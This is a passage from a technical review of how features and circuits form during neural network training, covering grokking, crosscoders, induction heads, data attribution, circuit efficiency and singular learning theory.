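- Restricted loss is the loss when only the terms for the sum $a+b$ at the five key frequencies remain, along with a constant. It falls as the rotation circuit becomes able to solve the task by itself.
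- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies alone are missing. A memorised table of answers should be spread over many frequencies and hardly suffer, so a rise means that the network has come to rely on the circuit even for examples it had memorised.

Together with the test loss, they divide the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
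|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

According to the two progress measures, the network started building its addition circuit more than 8,000 epochs before test accuracy rose at around epoch 10,000. The circuit was largely in place before the test loss dropped, but it became apparent in the network's answers to new questions only in the last phase, when the network lost what it had memorised.

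These measures depend on knowing the final network's five frequencies. If the network had built and then discarded a similar circuit on other frequencies, restricted loss would not show it. Nanda and colleagues could apply the measures only after training, and they acknowledge that they could not predict when the sudden improvement would come. Their analysis also took much manual work on a network with a single task. Barez and colleagues note that grokking experiments differ from language model training in dataset size, the number of passes over the data and the penalty on large weights. Nobody has shown that the numbers hold for language models.

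In language models, too, mechanisms have appeared before the abilities they support. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which syntax-following attention patterns formed before scores on a grammar test improved, and another in which circuits for recalling facts formed while factual knowledge had plateaued. They add that nearly all such evidence is retrospective. So is the evidence for stages found with the local learning coefficient, which measures a solution's complexity from the shape of the loss around it.

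### One dictionary for every checkpoint

Both approaches so far start from a mechanism that someone has already identified. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, wanted to date tens of thousands of features without choosing them in advance. An obvious way would be to train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, but then one would have to work out which feature in one list corresponds to which in the next. They used a crosscoder instead, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that reads the activations from all the checkpoints at once:

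$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta}W^{\theta}_{\text{enc}}\,a^{\theta}(x)+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat a^{\theta}(x)=W^{\theta}_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b^{\theta}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $a^\theta(x)$ is the activation of checkpoint $\theta$ on token $x$, and $\sigma$ is a function that leaves most features at zero. All the checkpoints share a single list of feature activations $f(x)$. Each checkpoint has its own decoder $W^\theta_{\text{dec}}$, which approximates the checkpoint's activations from that list.

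The length of a feature's vector in a checkpoint's decoder measures the feature's strength at that checkpoint. Crosscoder training penalizes each feature's activation multiplied by this length, which drives the length towards zero at any checkpoint the feature does not help reconstruct. To check this measure, Ge and colleagues compared the lengths with the results of linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations.

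They applied the method to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B (160 million and 6.9 billion parameters), using 32 of the 154 public checkpoints. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random starting weights, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 but reached full strength at very different times. Some appeared abruptly and some gradually. The loss was already falling fast before step 1,000, apparently because the model was learning the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, which fits the n-gram comparison.

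In the larger model, Ge and colleagues used simple rules to identify three types of feature. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features for induction and for the wider context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to appear later, but the relationship was weak. In a sample of 100 features from the smaller model, the correlation between the time of peak strength and a complexity rating by another language model was 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

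Induction features are dated much later in training than induction heads. At about 2 million tokens per step, the features' range of steps 10,000 to 100,000 corresponds to 20 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 2.5 to 5 billion for the heads. The two studies used different models and training data, and they also dated different things. Olsson and colleagues scored heads on copying random tokens, whereas Ge and colleagues followed 827 separate features, each of which may respond to a particular kind of repeated text. The date given for induction therefore depends on which indicator is used. Perhaps the general mechanism forms first and specialised features build on it for a long time afterwards, but neither study tested this.

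Ge and colleagues also found that most features changed direction sharply around step 1,000, so their directions before and after were almost at right angles. Searching an early checkpoint for a feature's final direction would therefore miss the feature. The crosscoder avoids this problem by allowing a different direction at each checkpoint. Its design reflects a choice to count a feature as the same one if it responds to the same inputs.

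A model may also use different features for the same task at different points in training. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of phrases like "near the desk", and the feature that contributed most to choosing the right verb changed during training. Giving "the agreement circuit" a single formation date would hide these changes.

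The results are subject to the usual doubts about learned dictionaries, whose contents can vary with the random seed. The method also dates features that form late in training less precisely, because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 10,000 and the last eight are nearly 14,000 steps apart. Memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, which limits how many can be added.

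### Sudden gains inside a smooth loss

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, start from the examples instead of the components. If a model picks up a hundred skills at a hundred different moments, each causing a sudden drop in the loss on a few examples, the average over all examples can still decline smoothly. Looking at each example's own loss curve helps, but one example may need several skills. They therefore divide up each example's loss again, by the direction in which the weights move. Their method, called POLCA, has three steps:

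1. At successive checkpoints, find the directions in weight space in which the total loss curves most sharply, and collect them into one set.
2. For each example $x$ and direction $b$, estimate how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement along $b$. To a first approximation this is $\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$, the slope of the example's loss in that direction multiplied by the distance the weights moved. A further term corrects for curvature.
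3. Add up these changes over training to get a curve for each example and direction, and group examples whose curves have a similar shape.

One test of POLCA used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer by position, because the model learns the positions at different times. It didn't isolate the cases that require carrying a 1, which made up at most 51% of any group. With POLCA, the highest share was 97%. POLCA groups the examples separately for each direction, so it produces more groups and has more chances of a high maximum, but one of the two leading directions alone gave a group with 90%.

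Kangaslahti and colleagues call a breakthrough hidden if it starts after the overall loss has flattened, here after step 1,000. They found hidden breakthroughs in 35.5% of the POLCA groups and in none of the groups from ordinary loss curves. Their formula takes the moment of greatest acceleration as the start of a breakthrough, and every curve has such a moment, even a nearly flat one. The percentage therefore measures how many groups accelerated most after step 1,000, but not how large the changes were.

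They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and found groups that correspond to points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical label, though the researchers chose the final wording of the labels by hand. For each direction, they had also set aside the examples whose loss rose along it, about half of the total. The results are therefore evidence that some kinds of example improve together and suddenly, but not that most do.

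An example's loss can drop suddenly along one direction without a sudden change in the model's behaviour, because movement along other directions can offset the drop. The example's actual loss, which reflects the model's predictions, may decline smoothly throughout. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and compute-heavy curvature calculations, which is why Kangaslahti and colleagues have so far used it only on small models.

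### Is the suddenness real?

Some changes look sudden only because of the metric used to measure them. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported "emergent" abilities, which seemed absent in smaller language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these were artefacts of metrics such as exact-match accuracy, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently. The whole answer is then right with probability $p^{10}$, so steady improvement on each token can look like a sudden gain in ability. As $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.7, accuracy rises only from 0.1% to 3%, but at 0.9 it is 35% and at 0.99 it is 90%.

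Barez and colleagues conclude that this explains some of the reported cases but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in the losses on single examples and in internal representations. Grokking is a clear example, because the test loss, which gives partial credit, drops suddenly as well as the accuracy rising. But a sudden change in a continuous measure doesn't show that the mechanism behind it formed suddenly. In the network that grokked, restricted loss, which is also continuous, had been falling well before the test loss dropped, because the mechanism was growing gradually.

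Something similar may be true of induction heads. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in controlled settings in which many heads gradually took on induction-like behaviour. The sharp change in the model came from their combined contributions, so a search for a single head that switched on at that moment would have failed.

Whether a change looks sudden also depends on the length of the run. A change at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens takes up a small part of a large model's training, about 1–2% of the way through by Olsson and colleagues' estimate. Their small models trained on only 10 billion tokens, so a change between 1 and 3 billion took up a fifth of the run.

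### Other runs, larger models and causes

Most of these dates come from a single training run. Trott describes a 2025 study in which Fehlauer and colleagues compared Pythia models that saw the same data in the same order but started from different random weights. The models' predictions became alike early, then diverged, and later slowly converged again, most clearly in the larger models. In Trott's own analyses, larger models also tended to agree earlier and more closely. Barez and colleagues report that abilities generally emerge at similar stages in different runs, though some runs differ considerably from the rest. A date from one run is therefore a reasonable first guess for another, and probably a better one for larger models.

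It is less certain how well the dates apply to much larger models. The largest model discussed here is the 13-billion-parameter transformer, and Ge and colleagues' larger model is about half that size. Trott, citing 2026 work by Michaelov and colleagues, says that the progression from short to longer word sequences has appeared in many models of different sizes trained on different texts. That supports the broad order of events, but not any particular date for a feature or a head.

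Knowing exactly when a feature or circuit formed doesn't explain why it formed or what effects it had. Olsson and colleagues raise this problem about their own result. Induction heads and in-context learning appear together, possibly because the heads produce the ability. But the model may also be learning at that moment to combine heads in different layers for the first time. Induction heads would then be one of several results of this change, and other mechanisms that form at the same time could account for much of the improvement. Both explanations predict the same curves, so telling them apart requires changing the training run and checking whether the heads and the ability still appear together.

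## What shows why a feature or circuit forms?

To say that something caused a component to form is to say what would have happened without it: the component would have formed later, differently or not at all. A single training run can't show this, however many checkpoints researchers save, because everything in the run changes together. They need at least two runs that differ in the suspected cause and in as little else as possible. The possible causes are of several kinds:

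- Data: which examples the model sees, how often and in what order.
- Objective: what the loss rewards and penalises.
- Architecture: what the network can compute, and how easily.
- Earlier components: parts of the network that a later part builds on or competes with.
- Chance: the random seed, which sets the starting weights and often the order of the data.

Olsson and colleagues tested whether the transformer's architecture affects when in-context learning develops. They changed it so that a head could look up a position by the token before it, so an induction head no longer needed a head in an earlier layer to supply that information. One-layer models then developed the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and deeper models developed it sooner. The need to coordinate two layers is therefore part of why in-context learning usually develops when it does.

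Because of chance, a component may form in one run and fail to form in another with the same settings. An experiment of this kind therefore measures a tendency. If $F$ means that the component has formed by a given step, the effect of changing the training setup from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$P(F\mid s')-P(F\mid s),$$

where the probabilities are taken over random seeds. One can compare average formation times or scores in the same way.

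### Suppressing syntactic attention

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues changed the training objective to control one kind of component in BERT, a transformer that learns by predicting hidden words in a text. In ordinary training, some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between an adjective and its noun. This syntactic attention appears abruptly, and soon afterwards the model improves on BLiMP, a test made of pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence with "himself". The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

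The order of events suggests that syntactic attention leads to grammatical ability. But across 25 BERT models trained with different seeds, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. To settle the matter, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{words}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\gamma(i,j).$$

The sum covers pairs of grammatically linked words, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight that any head places from one word to the other, added up over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. The results are averages over three seeds:

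| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |

The second row is evidence that suppression did not lower the grammar scores just by making the model worse in general, because the models with promoted attention had the highest loss of all and did no worse on BLiMP. Still, the difference between suppressed and ordinary models is a little under twice its standard error at both points in training, which is not overwhelming evidence. The suppressed models also kept some grammatical ability, since they scored above the 50% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention necessary for complex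 grammar, but also say that the model eventually learns other ways to represent some of it.

The penalty may also have affected more than syntax. Grammatically linked words are often adjacent, so penalising attention between them discourages attention to nearby words in general. The suppressed models did attend less to nearby words. Chen and colleagues accept that the true cause may be something closely associated with syntactic attention. Penalising attention between neighbouring words that have no grammatical link would help separate the effect of syntactic attention from that of attention to nearby words.

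A penalty applied from the first training step gives the network a chance to learn the same ability without these heads. Ablating the heads in a finished model would instead test whether that model depends on them. By then the rest of the network has developed alongside the heads and may fail without them, even if it could have learned the ability another way.

Chen and colleagues also varied when the penalty ended. Under suppression, the loss began to fall early, at around 6,000 steps, apparently because the models learned to use more distant context. If the penalty ended at 3,000 steps, syntactic attention appeared sooner and rose more sharply than in ordinary training. Longer suppression weakened this rise and eventually eliminated it. They conclude that the two strategies compete, so a model that has adopted one may never develop the other. An earlier component can thus explain why a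 later one is missing. Brief suppression gave a small advantage in loss at 100,000 steps, but this was gone by 300,000.

### Holding activations fixed

A penalty in the loss influences a component only indirectly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a more direct method, which they call clamping. Throughout training, they overwrote chosen activations with the values a working mechanism would produce, while gradient descent trained the rest of the network.

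The experiment uses two-layer transformers without MLPs. Each input shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model has to give the repeated character's label. The labels change at random from one input to the next, so the model can't memorise them. At first it guesses between the two labels and is right half the time. After a long plateau, accuracy rises abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads form.

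The usual two-head circuit divides here into three parts. One is the first-layer head, and the other two are functions of the induction head, which matches the final character to the right label and copies that label to the output.

A simplified version of a model by Singh and colleagues shows how three parts can produce a plateau. Let the numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for the quality of each part, and let the loss be $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent then raises $a$ at a rate proportional to

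$$(1-abc)\,bc.$$

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.1, $a$ improves at a rate of only about 0.01, because improving one part hardly lowers the loss while the other two are poor. With $b$ and $c$ clamped at 1, the rate becomes $1-a$, so $a$ improves quickly from the start and slows only as it approaches 1.

Clamping parts of the real circuit gave much the same picture:

| Clamped | Still learning | Course of the loss |
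|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three parts | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| First-layer head | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 |
| Copying | First-layer head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 |
| First-layer head and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |
| First-layer head and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |

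The abrupt change therefore seems to come from parts that each learn smoothly but depend on one another. These results suggest that copying the right token is part of the delay. Earlier work focused on how the head finds that token and often assumed that copying it was easy. Singh and colleagues also clamped only where the first-layer head attends, which researchers often use as a progress measure. The loss curve kept much the same shape, which means this attention pattern alone can't explain the delay.

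Clamping can also distinguish between causes of the same delay. The induction circuit forms later when there are more kinds of character or more labels. With the other parts clamped, more kinds of character slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by slowing copying, though they did not test this.

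The experiment isolates each part of the circuit by making the other parts work perfectly from the first training step, which never happens in ordinary training. It shows what delays the circuit's formation in this small network on one artificial task. In a language model, the same parts may also serve other purposes and so improve early for other reasons.

### Tracing a head to its training examples

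Singh and colleagues varied broad properties of the data, whereas Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the particular examples that help a head form. They studied induction heads and previous-token heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters.

Their method estimates what would happen to a head if one training example $z$ counted for slightly more. If $f$ measures how well the head does its job and $\theta_h$ stands for the head's own weights, the influence of $z$ is

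$$I(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_h}L(z)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h}f.$$

Training on $z$ moves the weights in the direction $-\nabla L(z)$, and $\nabla f$ is the direction that improves the head. The score is high when the two directions align. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss, and its inverse emphasizes directions where the loss is flat, because a small gradient moves the weights further there. For induction heads, $f$ is the amount by which the head raises the logit of the correct next token in repeated random sequences.

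In the smallest model, Chen, Luo and Pan scored all 1,024,000 examples from the thousand training steps in which the induction head formed. They then retrained the model, either ignoring the 100,000 highest-scoring examples or adding extra copies of them. Removing the examples delayed or weakened the head during this period, and adding copies made it form sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random examples had little effect. The results were similar in the other three models.

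The high-scoring examples, such as XML, program code, LaTeX and strings of nonsense, were full of repetition, which makes sense for a head that continues repeated patterns. A control set with matching repeated word pairs and triples, drawn from similar kinds of text, helped the head less, so repetition of short phrases was not the whole explanation. Chen, Luo and Pan had a language model extract patterns from the top examples and write programs to generate new text like them. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the period by 10–16% in all four models.

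The top examples affect how fast the head forms, but much of the remaining data can also produce it. The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without these examples, and the induction score still rose when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples during part of the formation period. The researchers describe the top examples as both necessary and sufficient for the head, but these results don't support that in the strict sense.

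The experiment also bears on whether induction heads produce in-context learning or only appear at the same time, which Olsson and colleagues left open. Removing the top examples weakened both and adding copies strengthened both, so the link is more than a coincidence of timing. But repetitive text could simultaneously improve several mechanisms for using earlier text, and Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that such confounders may exist. Blocking the heads without changing the data would be a stronger test.

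A single head's score can be a poor guide to the mechanism as a whole. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads became weaker after an intervention while others became stronger. The formula also covers only the chosen head's weights, so if an example helps an induction head by first improving the previous-token head that feeds it, the score will miss that contribution.

### Two questions about one example

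A training example's contribution can mean how the model would differ if someone retrained it without that example. It can also mean how much the model changed, in a particular run, at the step that used the example, given the model's state at the time.

Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, which starts at 0, and a component counts as formed once $w$ reaches 0.5. Two identical examples, X and Y, each move $w$ half of the remaining distance to 1. If X comes first, it moves $w$ from 0 to 0.5, and Y then moves it to 0.75.

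| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Change in $w$ during this run | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Fall in final $w$ after retraining without it | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this run, X formed the component, but if the model is retrained without X, Y forms it instead and the final weight is only 0.25 lower. If Y had come first, it would have contributed more in the run, but the retraining results would be the same. Both answers are correct. The first row is useful for investigating how a particular model acquired a component, and the second for deciding what to remove from the next model's training data.

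The effects of removing single training examples also don't always add up. In this case, removing X or Y alone lowers the final weight by 0.25, but removing both lowers it by 0.75, because neither is there to replace the other. Ranking examples by their individual effects can therefore underestimate what a group contributes.

The formula in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* estimates the result of retraining. Its derivation assumes that training has found the weights with the lowest average loss, then calculates how that minimum would move if one example counted more. It does not account for the order of the data. A head that is still forming is not at such a minimum, so the scores are best treated as a ranking that needs testing by actual retraining. Other methods follow the training run itself. TracIn, which Barez and colleagues survey, adds up an example's estimated effects at the points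 in training where the model used it.

For induction heads, exactly when an example appears in training may matter little. Chen, Luo and Pan replaced the top examples from steps 1,400–1,500 with top examples from earlier or later in training, and these also worked better than random ones. So a shortage of suitable examples before the sudden change probably doesn't explain its timing. Order may still matter for other components. In the BERT experiments, whether syntactic attention developed depended strongly on when the penalty ended.

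### What the seed can explain

Singh and colleagues also trained their network with only one second-layer head active at a time, always from the same starting weights. Every head learned the task alone, but at a different speed. The fastest was also the first to become an induction head when all eight trained together, and it became the strongest. Since the heads share an architecture and a task, their random starting weights probably gave this one its lead. But the second head to emerge in the full network was among the slowest when it trained alone, so starting weights don't fully explain the order. The presence of the first head may have helped the second.

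The reason a particular head became an induction head may differ from the reason the network forms induction heads at all. Chance can determine which head becomes one, even when the task and architecture make it very likely that some head will.

Comparing seeds can also miss a cause. Across the 25 BERT models, there was no link between syntactic attention and grammar scores, yet suppressing that attention lowered the scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain amount of syntactic attention but gains nothing from more. This would explain both results, and also why promoting the attention did so little for grammar. If all 25 models were above that threshold, comparing them could not show that grammar depends on the attention.

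A few seeds are enough to detect a large effect, but a moderate one is easy to miss. Suppose a component forms in 90% of ordinary runs and in 60% of runs with some data removed. In a set of three runs without the data, the component would still form in all three about one time in five, and the data would seem to make no difference.

The range of conditions tested matters as much as the number of runs. Chen, Luo and Pan retrained their models with Pythia's original seeds and data order, so their results do not average over different seeds and orders. They also ranked examples for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain those models to test the rankings. Their causal evidence shows that certain repetitive examples speed up the formation of induction heads in Pythia models of up to 160 million parameters, under one training recipe.

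## Can theory predict which solution training will reach?

Retraining experiments show what one change did under one training recipe, whereas a theory of training should predict what a network will learn. This is hard because many settings of the weights can fit the same training data, and some of them use different mechanisms and give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. A solution here means one such setting together with the similar settings around it. Two theories have made testable predictions about which solution training will reach. When two solutions fit the data equally well, one theory predicts that training favours the one with smaller weights, and the other bases its prediction on the shape of the loss around the weights.

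### Circuit efficiency

A network that groks gets every training example right long before it generalises, so it is puzzling that it changes its method at all. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trace the change to weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises large weights:

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

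Here $\theta$ is the list of all the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term, the ordinary loss, keeps falling as the network assigns higher probability to the right answers, which takes larger logits and therefore larger weights. The second term pushes the weights back down. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same logits from smaller weights. When two circuits both get the training examples right, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and shrinking the other.

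Grokking requires a generalising circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this with a simulation in which both circuits were fixed lookup tables and only their strengths could change. The simulation reproduced the delayed improvement. When they made the generalising table less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, it fell without a delay.

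Whether the memorising or the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces the same logits with smaller weights, depends on the size of the training set. Memorising another example requires larger weights, whereas a circuit that can already add handles the new example without them. Memorisation should therefore be more efficient for very small training sets and generalisation for large ones, with a critical size in between. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise. These networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits when the dataset was larger, while dataset size made no difference in networks that had generalised.

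The existence of a critical size led them to predict two behaviours that nobody had reported. The first, which they called ungrokking, should occur when a network that has already generalised continues training on a small enough part of the same data. Memorisation then becomes the more efficient solution, and the network should go back to it. In the experiment, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero once the smaller dataset was below a certain size. The drop was sharp and came at the same size for every strength of weight decay they tried. They had predicted this too, because the strength of weight decay doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient. This was a demanding prediction, since one might easily have expected stronger weight decay to protect the generalising circuit.

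The second behaviour, semi-grokking, is a late improvement that stops partway because the two circuits are about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums, and at least six ended this way, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%. This is weaker support for the theory, which allowed for semi-grokking but would also have allowed one circuit to dominate every time.

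Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, though more slowly, so the explanation is incomplete. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has some other bias with a similar effect. Their argument also gives no formula for the critical size or for how long grokking takes, and it relies on two clearly separate families of circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. A language model combines many mechanisms for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on. Few of them would get the training data right alone, so efficiency is harder to define.

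### Complexity as the shape of the loss

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, measures a solution's complexity in a way that doesn't depend on weight decay. It treats the loss as a landscape, where each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is the height there. Training moves downhill. In a neural network, the bottom of a valley is rarely a single point, because many changes to the weights don't change the loss. The theory measures the volume of weight settings whose loss is close to that at the bottom.

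Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The constant $c$ and the whole number $m$ matter much less. If $m$ is 1, halving $\epsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so a low LLC means that the volume shrinks slowly as $\epsilon$ gets smaller.

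With a single weight $w$ and loss $w^2$, the loss is below $\epsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\sqrt\epsilon$ and $\sqrt\epsilon$. The volume of this region is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, and the LLC is the exponent, ½. With loss $w^4$, which is flatter near its minimum, the LLC is ¼. Two weights with loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$ have an LLC of 1, but if the loss depends only on $w_1$, the LLC is ½ because the second weight doesn't affect the loss. A textbook statistical model with $d$ weights and one best setting has an LLC of $d/2$. A neural network's LLC can be far lower, so researchers use it to measure how complex a solution is, regardless of the total number of weights.

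Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead start from the weights $w^*$ they want to study and let a sampler wander nearby. The sampler takes noisy gradient steps and is also pulled back towards $w^*$. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss of the samples}-\text{loss at }w^*\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler prefers a low loss. If there is plenty of room, the sampler easily finds other settings that are nearly as good, and the estimate is low.

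The exact results of singular learning theory are about Bayesian learning, which works differently from gradient descent. A Bayesian learner gives every possible setting of the weights a probability, and raises the probability of those that predict the data well. The result is called the posterior. For two solutions A and B, after $n$ examples,

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\approx (L_B-L_A)\,n+(\lambda_B-\lambda_A)\log n,$$

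where $L$ is the average loss per example. The first term rewards accuracy and grows in proportion to the data. The second rewards simplicity and grows much more slowly. If the losses are equal, the simpler solution wins.

Suppose A has a loss higher than B's by 0.001 and an LLC lower by 50:

| Examples | Accuracy term | Simplicity term | Log odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −100 | +576 | +476 |
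| 671,000 | −671 | +671 | about 0 |
| 1,000,000 | −1,000 | +691 | −309 |

The learner strongly prefers A at 100,000 examples and B at 1,000,000. The switch itself is fast. The odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of A to 100 to 1 against it within about 10,000 examples, although neither solution has changed. Watanabe's theory calls such a switch a phase transition. (The formula leaves out smaller terms, which would move the switching point a little.)

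Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, reports a similar competition in transformers that learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. The models memorised the tasks when the training data contained few distinct ones, and learned a general method when it contained many. With an intermediate number, they learned the general method first and later replaced it with memorisation. The estimated LLC of the memorising solution rose with the number of tasks. This resembles the circuit efficiency account, in which the weight needed for memorisation rises with the size of the dataset.

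### Stages in small transformers

If training behaves like this, changes in the LLC should show when a network moves from one solution to another. Developmental interpretability is based on this idea. Many people use the term for any study of how a model changes during training, but Timaeus uses it more narrowly. Its researchers treat gradient descent as if it were Bayesian learning, use singular learning theory to work out what to expect and what to measure, and then take those measurements on networks trained in the ordinary way.

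In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small models. One was a two-layer language model without MLPs, with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and solved regression problems from examples in its input. They divided each run into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off, and looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure within each stage.

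| Model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Began to use word position and learned common short phrases |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads developed; the LLC fell |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| Language | After 17,000 | Nothing significant found |
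| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learned the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Became worse on unusually large inputs; many weights went to zero; the LLC fell |
| Regression | After 320,000 | Nothing significant found |

Other training runs gave similar divisions. An advantage of the LLC is that it can reveal a change before anyone knows what changed, whereas Nanda and colleagues could define their progress measures for modular addition only after working out the finished circuit. However, the LLC doesn't identify the change, and Hoogland and colleagues expect it to detect only large ones. In the language model, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to work together during the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed it. Only a separate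 measurement of those heads revealed this.

The stages are weaker evidence for the theory than the table may suggest. The researchers drew the boundaries first and then searched for changes to match, so some matches could be coincidences. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the results show the LLC and the model's structure changing together, but don't show that one causes the other. To do more than describe finished runs, the theory has to predict the effects of changes to training.

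### Choosing the data to get the solution

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) try to reverse the usual direction of interpretability. They start from the internal structure they want a network to have and calculate which changes to the training data should produce it.

They first need to know how the model's structure responds to its data, which they measure with susceptibilities. For a component $C$ and a token $y$ in context $x$, the susceptibility is

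$$\chi^{C}_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\big).$$

The covariance is taken over weight settings near the trained ones, drawn with the same kind of sampler that estimates the LLC. Here $\phi_C$ is how much the overall loss $L$ rises when only the component's own weights vary, and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that one token. If the changes to the component that raise $L$ the most also raise this token's loss especially strongly, extra training on the token would make those weight settings less likely. The average of $\phi_C$ would then fall, so the susceptibility is negative.

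Let $\mu$ be a list of such averages, one for each component or solution of interest, and let $h$ describe the mix of training data. For small changes,

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad dh=\chi^{\dagger}d\mu .$$

The first equation predicts how the structure responds to a change in the data. The second finds the change in the data needed to produce a desired change in the structure. It uses $\chi^\dagger$, the pseudoinverse of $\chi$, which gives the smallest such change in the data. For example, if one structural measure has susceptibilities of 3 and 4 to two kinds of text, the smallest change that raises it by 1 is 0.12 for the first kind and 0.16 for the second, since $3\times0.12+4\times0.16=1$. Some targets may be unreachable because no available change in the data affects them.

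Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the same 3-million-parameter language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. Earlier work had found that the second-strongest pattern in the model's susceptibilities links repeated phrases in the text to the induction heads and the heads that feed them. According to the equation, they could therefore control the circuit by giving more or less weight to tokens that score strongly on this pattern. They retrained the model with the loss on those tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four random seeds for each multiplier. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With 2 or 4, they formed sooner and scored higher on the prefix-matching test. Unmodified models usually had one induction head, while models trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

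This confirms the prediction, but it isn't a severe test, because anyone who knows what an induction head does could guess that it needs repeated phrases to learn from. The experiment also showed that the measurements found the right tokens, and that reducing those tokens' influence for the whole run nearly eliminated the heads. When Chen, Luo and Pan removed only the most influential examples from part of training, the heads still formed eventually.

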